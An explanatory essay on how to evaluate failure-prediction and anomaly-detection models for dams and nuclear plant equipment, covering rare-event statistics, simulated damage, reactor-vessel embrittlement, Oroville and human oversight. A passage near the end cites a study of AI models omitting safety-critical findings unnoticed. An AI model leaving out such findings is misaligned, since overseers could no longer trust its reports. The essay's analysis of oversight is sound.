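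The dam-breach study shows why. It used 166 records of incidents at earth and rock dams between 1980 and 2023, of which 95 were breaches, and its model was 89.5 percent accurate. The researchers built the model to study what causes breaches, and data with more than half breaches suits that purpose. But suppose a model of similar quality, with 90 percent recall and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, were used as a warning system. On the 166 records, about 92 percent of its alarms would be right. In a fleet where one dam in 10,000 fails each year, about one alarm in 1,100 would be right. The model might do somewhat better in practice, because even the dams in the study that survived had cracks, leaks or other trouble, and sound dams should be easier to recognize as safe.

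Researchers sometimes combine precision and recall into a single number, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (Mahamadou Saley, Moyaux and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores for a model that predicts failures of a piece of nuclear equipment. Using data alone, the model could predict failures only 3 hours ahead and scored 56 percent. With experts' knowledge of the equipment added, it could predict them 24 hours ahead and scored 93 percent, though a day's notice is still too short for planning an outage. An F1 score also doesn't show which kind of error a model makes, since 56 percent could mean 40 percent precision and 95 percent recall, or the reverse. Precision that low would waste a lot of work on false alarms, while recall that low would mean missing 60 percent of failures.

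Another common score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen failing dam above a randomly chosen sound one. AUC does not depend on how rare failures are, so a model with a high AUC can still be right in only one alarm in a thousand. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that AUC can mislead when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

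They also show that owners should log false alarms and misses separately. In their calculations for a self-driving car's safety monitor, an assessor who knew only the total number of errors could regain confidence in the monitor after one error if it then ran long enough without another. An assessor with the same limited prior knowledge who also knew which kind of error it was could not justify any confidence, however long the monitor ran without another error. Logging only the total made the evidence look better than it was. The second assessor could justify confidence only with prior evidence about how rare each kind of error could be.

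Some models give a probability instead of an alarm, and an owner can check whether those probabilities are calibrated. If the model gives 200 pumps a 10 percent chance of failing within a year, about 20 of them should fail. Calibration matters because an engineer may use the probability in a risk calculation. But it doesn't show that the model gives higher probabilities to the pumps that are more likely to fail. A program that gives every dam the average chance of 1 in 10,000 is calibrated, but it doesn't help an owner decide which dam to inspect.

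Calibration is also hardest to check for the rare events that matter most. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 dams a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, so that one failure is expected. The chance of seeing no failures that year is 37 percent if the model is right and 14 percent if the true risk is twice as high. A year without failures would therefore hardly help the owner tell whether the model is right or the risk is double what it predicts.

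### Failures from other designs and eras

The ten failures in the example are even weaker evidence if they happened to different kinds of dam. Suppose eight of them were old embankments with no filter, and the owner's dam has a modern one. Only two failures are then closely relevant, and catching both supports a detection rate of just 22 percent. The other eight should count for something, but it is hard to say how much. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two software products are, and comparing dams is difficult in much the same way.

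Conservative Bayesian inference gives some idea of how quickly evidence from one setting loses value in another as confidence in the comparison falls. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a self-driving car has covered 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is just enough to support the safety claim there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, the car needs another 19 million miles in the second city. At 80 percent, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required, partly because the assessor had a strong prior about the car in the first city but could rely only on the comparison in the second.

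More data from the old setting doesn't remove the doubt. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor has seen 200 clean driving scenarios in the new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises the assessor's confidence from 84 to about 90 percent, where it levels off. That limit depends on how sure the assessor was that the new setting is no worse than the old one. Similarly, a larger archive of failures at other dams helps a dam owner only as far as engineers can explain why those dams resemble the owner's.

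### A million readings from one pump

A sensor that records a pump's vibration every minute produces more than 500,000 readings a year, but they all describe one pump. If an unusual mounting leads to wrong predictions for that pump, the model will probably be wrong on every reading.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. With N readings in total, m from each pump, and a correlation ρ between readings from the same pump, the readings are worth about

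N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Take ten pumps with 1,000 readings each and a correlation of 0.5. The 10,000 readings are worth about 20. With a million readings from each pump they would still be worth about 20, so the owner can learn more only by adding pumps.

Developers can make this worse by assigning readings at random to the training and test sets, because readings from the same failing pump then end up in both. The model can then score well by recognising that pump, which won't help it with a new one. Developers should keep all the data from each pump in a single set, and report how many separate pumps and failures the test contained.

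More failure-free tests can lower confidence in a system if the assessor doubts that the test results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, considered an assessor who is 75 percent confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and who slightly suspects that the test results depend on each other. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the system meets a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands first rises and then falls. This happens because a system that fails once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly fail at least once in a million tests, so a million tests without a failure start to suggest that the tests were too easy or that failures went unnoticed.

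This decline doesn't happen if there is some chance that the software has no faults, because fault-free software would also pass every test. Salako and Zhao think a simple reactor protection system could be fault-free, but not a self-driving car that relies on machine learning. It isn't reasonable to hope for a fault-free crack-finding network either, so an owner who sees no misses over a very long period should check how the plant would have noticed one.

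### When maintenance removes the evidence

If a model warns that a pump bearing is about to fail and a crew replaces it, the pump keeps running. The plant's records look the same whether the replacement prevented a failure or the old bearing would have lasted another ten years.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 pumps, of which 40 would fail within a year if nobody touched them. The model flags 50 pumps, including 30 of those 40. Its true precision is 60 percent and its true recall is 75 percent. Crews repair all 50, so the only failures that year are the 10 that the model missed. The owner can read this record in two ways, and both are wrong:

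| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| True performance | 60 percent | 75 percent |
| Counting every alarm without a failure as false | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Counting every alarm as a prevented failure | 100 percent | 83 percent |

A supplier has an obvious reason to prefer the last row. The other error can also do damage. If developers retrained the model on these records, it would learn not to predict failure from the warning signs of a worn bearing.

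The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad describes the same problem in self-driving cars. If a safety monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. Engineers have to work out from the recorded data what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends on the simulation they use. When the monitor doesn't intervene, they can observe what happens next. Similarly, maintenance engineers can observe whether a pump that the model passed later fails, provided nobody repairs it for some other reason.

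### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to examine the parts that crews remove. An engineer who doesn't know what the model predicted can cut open each bearing and measure the wear. In the example, this might show that 30 of the 50 bearings were badly worn and 20 were sound. The owner should decide beforehand how much wear counts as a defect, since almost any used bearing shows some. Examination can show that a bearing was defective, but not whether it would have failed before the next outage. The plant could sometimes find that out by running the removed part to failure on a test rig.

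Inspecting removed parts reveals false alarms but not misses, because crews open only the pumps the model flagged. To find misses, the owner has to check some pumps the model didn't flag, and should choose them at random. If staff chose the pumps they were already worried about, the results wouldn't represent the other unflagged pumps.

Here the model passed 950 pumps, and 10 of them were about to fail. If a crew opens 95 of the 950, it will find one of the ten on average, but about a third of the time it will find none. If it finds none, the 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper limit of about 3 percent, so as many as 30 of the passed pumps could be defective. If the removed bearings confirmed 30 real defects, the model's recall could then be as low as 30 out of 60, or 50 percent. One year's sample is therefore weak evidence, and an owner would need to combine several years or several plants. The crew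 can improve its chances of finding a defect by opening more of the pumps that the model only just passed, as long as the analysis accounts for the uneven sampling.

Parallel running avoids much of the difficulty. The owner records the model's predictions but keeps them from the people who plan the work, so maintenance continues as before and the model can't affect the outcomes used to judge it. This is especially informative under fixed-interval maintenance, because crews eventually open every pump and can compare what they find with what the model predicted. This is how Sizewell B counted the transmitters that monitoring had missed. The existing maintenance still prevents some failures, so the owner learns more about defects than about failures. Parallel running also takes time. With 40 failing pumps a year, a model would need more than seven years without a miss to support a recall of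 99 percent.

Parallel running also has an ethical limit. If the model predicts that an emergency pump will fail next week, somebody has to tell the plant. The owner should agree in advance which predictions are serious enough to disclose, and count those cases separately so they don't distort the results.

For cheap equipment with no safety role, an owner could leave a random sample of flagged machines unrepaired until they fail or reach their scheduled maintenance. This gives the clearest measure of precision, because the owner sees what happens without a repair. Doing this with a reactor's emergency pumps would be indefensible, because if a prediction were correct, the plant would have knowingly left a failing pump in service.

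Dam owners can use little of this. If an owner lowers a reservoir after an alarm and the dam survives, engineers can't cut the dam open to inspect it, and nobody would refill the reservoir to see whether the dam fails. Engineers can drill into the embankment or trace the leak with dye. If they find soil washing out, that confirms the model detected a real problem, but they still don't know whether the dam would have failed that year.

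## What can stand in for missing failures: normal behaviour, simulated damage and physical models

Dam owners can't collect failures the way a plant collects worn bearings, so anyone who builds a warning model for a dam has to test it on something else. Nuclear operators have the same problem with parts that have never failed, such as reactor vessels. The usual substitutes support different claims:

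| Substitute | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Records of normal behaviour | The model predicts a sound structure well and raises few false alarms | How often it would miss damage |
| Damage simulated on a computer | The model recognises the damage that engineers simulated | Whether real damage looks like that |
| Material samples aged ahead of the plant | How the material changes up to the conditions tested | What happens beyond those conditions |
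| Physical calculation | What would happen under loads that have never occurred | Any mechanism that the engineers left out |

### A formula for how a dam moves

The top of an arch dam can move by several centimetres over a year. The reservoir pushes the dam downstream, and warm weather expands the concrete and moves it back upstream. Since the 1960s engineers have described this with the hydrostatic-season-time (HST) model, which adds together the effects of water level, season and ageing:

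y = a₀ + (a₁h + a₂h² + a₃h³ + a₄h⁴) + (b₁ sin d + b₂ cos d) + ct + ε

Here y is the displacement of one point, h is the depth of water, d is the day of the year written as an angle (2π × day ÷ 365), and t is the time since the records began. Engineers choose the coefficients that fit past readings most closely. The last term, ε, is the residual, the difference between the reading and the value the rest of the formula gives.

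Mata, Salazar and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Machine Learning Models for Structural Dam Behaviour Interpretation and Prediction*, fitted a formula of this kind to Salamonde, a 75-metre arch dam in Portugal. The version that worked best had one water term and no ageing term:

y = 42.1 − 26.4h⁴ − 12.4 sin d − 12.6 cos d

The result is in millimetres, with upstream movement positive. h⁴, sin d and cos d are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With the reservoir at its highest level in the data, the formula gives about 12 millimetres upstream in mid-August and 6 millimetres downstream in mid-February. At that level, a reading of 6 millimetres downstream is therefore normal in February but 18 millimetres from the expected value in August, and a single fixed limit that allowed it in February would also allow it in August.

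The method assumes that the dam's structure didn't change much during the years used for fitting, and that engineers can separate the effects of water, season and time. The separation is only approximate, because the water level also affects the temperature inside the concrete.

The ageing term, ct, can hide damage. If a crack grows steadily throughout the fitting period, the term absorbs the resulting movement and the residuals stay small. Without the term, the movement shows up in the residuals, but engineers still have to distinguish it from noise. At Salamonde the residuals drifted slightly upstream, but a straight line explained less than a tenth of their variation, so Mata and colleagues drew no conclusion from the drift.

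### Setting the alarm

To set an alarm, engineers decide how large a residual they will accept. According to Nogara and Bolzon, they commonly base this limit on the standard deviation, a percentile or the range of past residuals.

In an invented example, the residuals at each instrument follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and the alarm sounds at 3 millimetres in either direction. Even if the dam is undamaged, about 0.27 percent of residuals will exceed that limit. An owner who reads 50 instruments every week takes 2,600 readings a year and should expect about seven false alarms. Lowering the limit to 2 millimetres would raise this to about 118.

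If a crack shifts one of the points by 1.5 millimetres, each reading has only about a 7 percent chance of exceeding the 3-millimetre limit and setting off the alarm. Averaging 16 independent readings would make the shift obvious, because their mean has a standard deviation of 0.25 millimetres. But averaging helps less than this calculation suggests, because errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be in the same direction. It also takes almost four months to collect 16 weekly readings, which may be acceptable for a slow crack but not for a leak that is carrying soil out of an embankment.

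Engineers also can't tell from an alarm alone what caused it. A faulty instrument can produce the same residual as a crack. The HST formula uses the time of year in place of measured temperature, so an unusually cold winter produces large residuals even in a healthy dam. Some engineers use measured temperatures instead, though Mata and colleagues report that it is hard to choose which of the many thermometers to include.

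### What machine learning changes

The HST model fixes the shape of each effect in advance, whereas a machine-learning model can learn it from the data, including combined effects, such as a rise in water level that moves the dam more in cold weather. According to *Soft Computing and Machine Learning in Dam Engineering* (Hariri-Ardebili, Salazar and colleagues, 2023), such methods spread among dam engineers in the late 1990s and early 2000s, mainly to capture behaviour too complex for HST. With these models too, the alarm usually depends on the residual.

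More flexible models can predict less accurately than simpler ones. Mata and colleagues trained four machine-learning models on Salamonde's readings from 2000 to 2014 and tested them on 2015 to 2019, alongside the HST formula. All four fitted the training years better than the formula, but the formula was slightly more accurate on the new years. The machine-learning models had partly learned chance patterns in the training data, which is called overfitting.

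Mata and colleagues used mostly default settings and few inputs, so their comparison doesn't show how well each model could perform at its best. The reservoir stayed high throughout the test years, so the test gave little evidence about predictions at low water. When they varied the inputs, some models produced physically implausible curves where data were scarce. The tree-based models, which sort past cases into groups and average each group, gave nearly constant predictions outside the range of the training data. Mata and colleagues advise against using any of these models, including the regression formula, outside that range. This is a serious limit for a safety tool, since an extreme flood or an emergency drawdown can take a dam beyond the conditions in the training data.

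Newer studies confirm that no method is always the most accurate. Nogara and Bolzon describe one comparison in which random forests, a tree-based method, had an average error of 3 millimetres, against 3.8 for a neural network. In another, three methods all had errors between 1.8 and 2 millimetres. No machine-learning model was consistently best across displacement records from three dams, and HST did comparatively well on two records with strong trends and little data. Nogara and Bolzon found that the choice of inputs and of training and test periods often affected the results more than the choice of method.

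Models that learn from the order of past readings have done better. In one study of uplift pressure (the water pressure pushing up under a dam), these models cut the average error from more than 0.8 metres of water to between 0.15 and 0.23 metres.

However, a smaller prediction error doesn't necessarily make a better alarm. In another study, a neural network predicted displacement to within about 0.3 millimetres when its inputs included related movements elsewhere in the dam, and to within 0.8 to 0.95 millimetres when the researchers removed some of that information. But if a crack moves two neighbouring points by 3 millimetres, a model that predicts one from the other will include the movement in its prediction, and the residual will stay small.

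Using recent readings from the same instrument creates a similar problem. A point that drifts by 0.1 millimetres a week moves about 5 millimetres in a year, but a model that starts each forecast from last week's reading may never be wrong by more than a fraction of a millimetre. An owner comparing models should therefore ask how large a change each would detect and how soon, as well as how closely it predicts normal readings.

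### A benchmark with no damage in it

In 2022 the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD) ran a public comparison on an unnamed 45-metre arch dam in southern France. The entries fill nineteen papers in *16th International Benchmark Workshop on Numerical Analysis of Dams* (Klun, Kryžanowski and Humar, 2024). The organisers gave participants about 700 displacement readings from each of two instruments, covering 2000 to 2012, and water levels and air temperatures up to 2017. Participants had to predict the later displacements and set warning levels, and could also predict crack opening, water pressure and seepage.

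Rosin-Corre and Noret (2022), in *Displacements prediction of an arch dam LSTM versus HST models*, preferred models based on data to a structural analysis because they had a long record and expected few delayed effects and no major nonlinear behaviour. They compared HST with an LSTM, a neural network that keeps a memory of earlier readings. Such models are easiest to justify under those conditions, which a dam that is starting to crack may not meet.

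The organisers supplied only valid measurements, so participants didn't have to find broken instruments. However, workers had cleaned the drainage system in September 2008, and the organisers warned that any analysis of the records had to take this into account. Routine maintenance can change a dam's normal behaviour, and a model that doesn't account for it may flag the improvement as a fault.

Nogara and Bolzon say that public datasets such as this one mainly record normal conditions. They can show how often a warning level would trigger false alarms, but rarely whether it would trigger an alarm when one was needed. Industrial participants in the benchmark tended to choose simple models. One used an extended HST formula for displacement and neural networks only for leakage.

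Where researchers do test detection, a method with a high score can still miss many anomalies. In one comparison that Nogara and Bolzon review, 99.6 percent of the best neural network's alarms were correct, but it caught only 48 percent of the anomalies. Those anomalies were measurement errors, not damage to a dam.

### Cracks made in a computer

Engineers can simulate examples of damage with the finite-element method, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates how they push on each other. Salazar, Conde and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection in Dam Behaviour with Machine Learning Classification Models*, did this for an 81-metre arch dam in Spain.

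The researchers built a model of the dam and its foundation from about 173,000 pieces, ran it with five years of recorded water levels and air temperatures, and compared the calculated movements with measurements. They then made seven copies of the model, each with a crack in a place where arch dams often crack. They made each crack by separating the faces of neighbouring pieces so that the joint could no longer resist being pulled apart. They ran each copy with the same five years of data, recorded the daily movement at 28 measuring stations, and added random noise to imitate instrument error. They then trained classifiers on the earlier years and tested them on later ones.

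When the training data included all seven cracks, the classifiers misclassified fewer than 0.5 percent of days. But a real crack may not match a simulated one, so Salazar and colleagues trained other classifiers on normal behaviour and four of the cracks, then tested them on the remaining three. For the three unfamiliar cracks, a random forest recognised 52, 67 and 90 percent of the cracked days, and a support vector machine, another common classifier, recognised 57, 54 and 98 percent. Both raised false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of sound days, but they classed many days with unfamiliar cracks as normal.

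A third design learned only from normal behaviour and flagged anything different. It detected 86 percent of days with a crack and raised false alarms on about 5 percent of days without one, or about 19 days a year with daily readings. To reduce such errors, the researchers treated a result as firm only if it matched the previous day's. This design is the most practical of the three because it needs no simulated damage for training, although its detection rate still comes from simulated cracks.

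Some cracks moved the dam much more than others. One at the upstream base opened when the reservoir was high and temperatures were low, and it clearly changed the readings. The dam's own load kept one at the downstream base shut most of the time, so the dam moved almost as if it were undamaged. Salazar and colleagues warn that some changes may be no larger than measurement error. A better algorithm can combine weak signals from several instruments, but if the damage hardly changes any of their readings, the owner needs a different instrument or an inspector who can see the crack.

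### When the model and its test share a mistake

Training and testing on the same simulation is also risky, because an error in the simulation affects both. Salazar and colleagues assumed that the concrete behaves elastically, which means it returns to its original shape once the load is gone. If a real crack grows each time the reservoir fills, neither their training data nor their test data would include that growth.

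Suppose a simulated crack moves a measuring point by 2 millimetres, the alarm sounds above 1 millimetre, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.3 millimetres. The alarm will catch the simulated crack more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if the real foundation behaves differently and the crack moves the point by only 0.6 millimetres, the alarm will catch it about 9 percent of the time. Simulating another 10,000 cases would make the 99.9 percent figure more precise but would not reveal that the simulated movement is too large.

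Good agreement between the simulation and measurements from the healthy dam supports the values used for the water load, the temperature and the stiffness of the sound concrete, but it is much weaker evidence about how the dam would move after cracking. *Exploring Purpose-Driven Methods and a Multifaceted Approach in Dam Health Monitoring Data* (2025) names uncertain material properties as a weakness of models built on physical laws, and recommends combining these models with machine learning. The combination can correct a simulation where there are measurements to compare it with, but there are usually none for damage.

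An owner can make the test more demanding by asking a second team to build the test cases with different software and assumptions. The team should vary poorly known properties, such as foundation stiffness, and report the detection rate for each case rather than an average. If a plausible change in the assumed stiffness drops the rate from 99 to 20 percent, the owner should plan on the lower figure until there are better measurements.

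As with synthetic weld flaws, it is better still to test on real damage, which is possible for surface cracks because cameras can record them. In one study that Nogara and Bolzon describe, a model trained on photographs of cracks in roads and other concrete was tested on real cracks in a dam. Its average precision, a measure that reflects both missed cracks and false alarms, was 24.7 percent. Adding artificial images made to resemble that dam raised the score to 53.9 percent. The artificial images clearly helped, but the test on real cracks also showed that the model still needed much improvement.

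### Steel that ages ahead of the reactor

For reactor vessels, nuclear engineers have a better substitute for failure data than simulation. A vessel's steel is tough when warm but can crack suddenly when cold, and neutrons from the core gradually raise the temperature below which it becomes brittle. If an accident sends cold water into a hot, pressurized vessel, a small flaw in brittle steel could grow through the wall. No power reactor's vessel has failed this way, so engineers have no failures to learn from, and replacing a vessel is hardly practical.

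Instead, operators place capsules holding samples of the vessel's own steel inside it, usually closer to the core than the wall is. They periodically remove a capsule and break the samples with a swinging hammer at different temperatures, which shows how far the temperature at which the steel changes from tough to brittle has shifted. If a capsule receives neutrons twice as fast as the wall, after 40 years it has the dose that the wall will reach after 80.

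Engineers fit a trend curve to results from many reactors so they can predict the shift for a particular steel. The long-standing US formula, in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.99, is

shift = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log₁₀ f)

CF is a chemistry factor, in degrees Fahrenheit, that depends on the copper and nickel content of the steel. The neutron dose f is in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre. For a steel with a CF of 100, the shift is 100 degrees at a dose of 1, 129 at 3 and 144 at 6. If the vessel reaches a dose of 3 after 40 years and 6 after 80, the formula predicts only 15 degrees of further shift in the second 40 years.

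Engineers add the shift and a safety margin to the steel's original transition temperature. For pressurized water reactors, US rules compare the result with a screening limit of 270°F for plates and lengthwise welds and 300°F for welds that run around the vessel. A lengthwise weld that started at 60°F, with a shift of 144°F and a margin of 56°F, would come to 260°F, which is within the 270°F limit.

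The result depends heavily on whether the curve flattens at high doses. In the formula, the predicted shift levels off, peaks at a dose of about 25 and then declines. That peak and decline come from the equation chosen, and no one has observed them in steel. NRC staff have since found that the formula can underestimate the shift at high doses. If the true shift in the example were 180 degrees instead of 144, the error would use up nearly two thirds of the margin. The vessel would still be below the limit, but an engineer who corrected the shift and kept the same margin would get 296°F, and the weld would no longer pass.

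Machine learning doesn't remove this difficulty. A neural network may fit the existing samples better than the formula, but its predictions for higher doses depend on how it happens to extend the pattern. A tree-based model's predictions would level off at the highest dose in its data, as those of the Salamonde models did beyond their range of water levels, so it would predict almost no further embrittlement in the years that matter most.

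Steel that receives its dose quickly may not age exactly as the wall does, and the capsule may not contain the weld most at risk. But capsules extend the range of the data by giving the operator measurements on real steel before the vessel reaches the same dose, in time to act on them. An operator seeking to run a reactor for 80 years should therefore rely on a model mainly within the doses that capsules have reached, and allow a larger margin beyond them.

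### Adding what experts know

Operators can also supplement scarce failure data with the knowledge of people who run the equipment. Mahamadou Saley and colleagues did this in the study where the F1 score rose from 56 to 93 percent, but the details of their experiment make that improvement much less convincing.

The study covered one machine that takes samples of nuclear material in cycles of 13 steps. The aim was to predict faults that would stop the machine from taking the sample. These faults were common enough that it produced about 6 samples a month instead of the intended 15. The data covered 55 cycles in 2021 and 2022, with sensor readings every minute.

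The data-only version used standard statistical methods to clean the readings and select inputs. For the other version, the researchers turned engineering documents and interviews with experts into rules, which helped them distinguish real anomalies from sensor errors and fill gaps in the readings. This version kept about 860,000 of the original 866,000 readings, compared with 790,000 in the data-only version. The researchers then trained the same three types of model on each version.

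However, the two versions predicted different things. The data-only models had to find 73 faults in 4,666 observations, or 1.6 percent. For the expert version, the researchers redefined the target and got 1,490 faults in 5,994 observations, or 25 percent. A higher share of faults makes a high F1 score easier to reach. A program that always predicted a fault would score about 3 percent on the first task and 40 percent on the second.

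The researchers also gave the expert version the cause, severity and consequences of each fault as inputs, and used severity and consequences to define the target. An operator wouldn't know this a day before the fault. If information recorded at the time of a fault reached the model's inputs, the model was partly given the answer. The results give some reason to suspect this. Faults are normally harder to predict further ahead, and the best data-only model fell from 56 percent at 3 hours to 12 percent at 24, but the best expert version improved slightly, from 90 to 93 percent.

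Expert knowledge may still have helped, especially in cleaning the data. To measure how much, the researchers would need to give both versions the same faults to predict, use only information available at the time of the forecast, and test on whole cycles left out of training. They tested the method on past data from a single machine and plan to try it in live operation and on other equipment.

### Oroville

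The spillway failure at Oroville in California, the tallest dam in the United States, is a hard test for all these substitutes. On 7 February 2017, a section of the main spillway's concrete chute broke apart while carrying about 52,500 cubic feet of water a second, roughly a third of what it had carried in 1997. Operators reduced the flow to limit the damage, and the lake rose until it ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The water eroded the hillside below so quickly that officials ordered more than 180,000 people to leave.

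The independent forensic team reported in January 2018 that water had most likely entered through cracks and joints in the chute and lifted part of the slab. The concrete was thin above the drains, the anchors were weak, and some of the rock underneath was badly weathered. The slab had cracked along the drains soon after construction, and the drains had carried a lot of water. Engineers at first considered this unusual but soon treated it as normal and a matter for routine repair. The danger went unrecognised in nearly 50 years of inspections and reviews, including potential failure modes analyses.

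A behaviour model of the main dam would almost certainly have raised no alarm, and correctly so, because the embankment was sound. The instruments didn't capture the pressure building up under the chute, so a model trained on their readings could not have detected it. Even a model of the drain flows would have treated high flows as normal, because they had been high from the start. It might have detected a rise over the years in drain flow for the same discharge down the chute, but only if someone had measured both consistently.

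Software that finds cracks in photographs wouldn't have solved the problem either. Inspectors already knew about the cracks, and crews had repaired them repeatedly. A model that learned priorities from those maintenance records would probably have recommended patching the cracks again.

Simulated damage could have helped if engineers had thought to simulate a slab lifting, but once they had thought of that, a short calculation would have been enough to raise concern. When fast water stops suddenly at a raised joint, its pressure rises by the equivalent of a column of water v² ÷ 2g high, where v is the water's speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 25 metres a second, that is about 32 metres of water. A concrete slab 0.4 metres thick weighs about as much as 1 metre of water, so just 3 percent of that pressure, spread beneath the slab, could offset its weight, leaving the anchors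 and the water on top to hold it down. These are round figures and not a reconstruction of Oroville, but they show why an engineer would want to check the drains, the anchors and the rock.

Therefore, a model of recorded behaviour, of any kind, would probably not have flagged this failure in time. The most useful evidence was in the original design and construction records, and the forensic team recommended periodic reviews that examine such records in much more depth than the federal five-year reviews did. A search assistant could make those records easier to find, but engineers would still have to work out from them how the slab could lift.

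## Whether human override protects against a wrong recommendation

Engineers reviewed Oroville's spillway for nearly 50 years without recognising the danger, and no model was influencing their judgement. An owner who treats a model's recommendations as advice relies on similar people to notice when those recommendations are wrong. They can do that only under certain conditions, and seeing the recommendations may change what they notice.

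### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a model recommends running a worn cooling-water pump for another year, but the reviewing engineer would rather open it at the next outage. To override the model, the engineer needs the authority to put the job back on the schedule and enough time to investigate. The engineer also needs information that didn't come through the model, such as an oil sample or the raw vibration record, and enough knowledge of bearings to interpret it. Finally, the engineer must be able to disagree without being punished, even if the crew finds a healthy bearing and a manager asks why the plant spent the money.

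Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, similarly advises companies in *AI Reg Lab* (2026) not to base major investments on a recommendation that nobody can explain or challenge. Replacing a steam generator at a nuclear plant would clearly be such an investment.

Maintenance engineers usually have more time than control-room operators, as Bye pointed out, but outages can be an exception. EPRI Journal describes ultrasonic analysts working under time pressure while the reactor is shut down, and an EPRI specialist in the article expects fatigue to affect them. The number of recommendations also limits the time for each review. If a model issues 400 a week and two engineers can each spare ten hours to review them, they have three minutes for each recommendation.

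A recommendation to do nothing is the hardest to review because there may be no message to review, only a pump missing from the week's list. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) examines AI models that leave out safety-critical findings because their task was too narrow. It argues that people become complacent about a model that usually scores well, so they don't challenge its omissions.

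An owner can make the omissions visible by listing every item the model cleared, with its latest reading and the date a person last examined it. Nobody will read 2,000 entries carefully every week, but an engineer could examine ten items chosen at random and the ten that have gone longest without being examined by a person.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

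These duties cover much of what the engineer with the pump needs. However, neither article sets a minimum time for a review or protects a reviewer who disagrees. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so one person could approve skipping a safety inspection. The Act also leaves open Bye's question of whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". As discussed earlier, many models at dams and nuclear plants may fall outside the high-risk class anyway.

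The NRC's staff take a more practical approach to control rooms. Their guide for reviewing human factors engineering, NUREG-0711, covers how a designer divides tasks between people and machines, what information each task requires and how the plant will train its staff. The designer also has to run trained crews through realistic scenarios, including equipment failures, and the plant's operator has to keep monitoring how people perform once it is running.

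NUREG-0711 deals mainly with control rooms and wouldn't normally apply to a maintenance planner's computer, but an owner could borrow its method. The owner would give maintenance engineers a set of past cases that includes some wrong recommendations, allow them as much time per case as they get in practice (three minutes, for example), and count how many of the wrong recommendations they catch.

The RegLab pilot considered AI that defines plant maintenance autonomously and AI that generates safety documentation. It brought together the Canadian, British and US regulators, EPRI, the IAEA, AI suppliers and nuclear licensees. According to Sefta and Smeatham, it focused on robust decision-making arrangements for using AI. If a plant used both applications, one system could drop an inspection and the other could draft the justification, so the reviewer might receive a well-written case that no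 person has thought through.

A sandbox exercise like this pilot, whose report EPRI published, can help determine who should approve a maintenance change, but it doesn't measure how often the approver would catch a mistake.

### Why two checks don't simply multiply

If a model misses 10 percent of defects and an inspector also misses 10 percent, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that both will miss only 1 percent. The correct calculation is

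chance that both miss = chance that the model misses × chance that the inspector misses when the model has missed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model and an inspector each miss 10 percent of defects. Together they miss 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) only if the inspector does as well on the defects the model missed as on the others. If seeing the model's "clear" raises the inspector's miss rate on those defects to 50 percent, together they miss 5 percent (0.1 × 0.5), five times as many.

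The model and the inspector can miss the same crack even if the inspector never sees the model's answer. In the earlier example, half of the cracks were open and half were tight, and the model missed 2 percent of the open ones and 18 percent of the tight ones. If the inspector has the same miss rates, (0.02² + 0.18²) ÷ 2, or about 1.6 percent, of all cracks are missed by both, because both miss tight cracks more often. Hiding the model's answer from the inspector prevents the rise to 5 percent but can't reduce the figure below 1.6 percent.

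Even at 5 percent, the inspector and the model together miss half as many defects as the inspector alone. But this assumes the inspector accepts every correct alarm. If the inspector dismisses a share r of them, together they miss a share of defects equal to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × r.

| Inspector's miss rate after a wrong "clear" | Correct alarms the inspector dismisses | Defects missed overall |
|---|---|---|
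| 10 percent | None | 1 percent |
| 50 percent | None | 5 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 14 percent |

In the last row, the inspector would have done better without the model. An owner therefore has to know how inspectors respond to wrong advice and to right advice, which tests of the model alone can't show.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where specialists also search images for signs of trouble. It suggests that a rise to 50 percent is possible, though the effect varies widely.

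One of the largest effects comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
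|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Even the very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But a wrong rating on a scale doesn't always mean a missed cancer, and the table doesn't show how well the readers would have done without a suggestion. Plant staff would also probably notice a model that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. A more accurate model would give bad advice less often, though it might also give people less reason to check.

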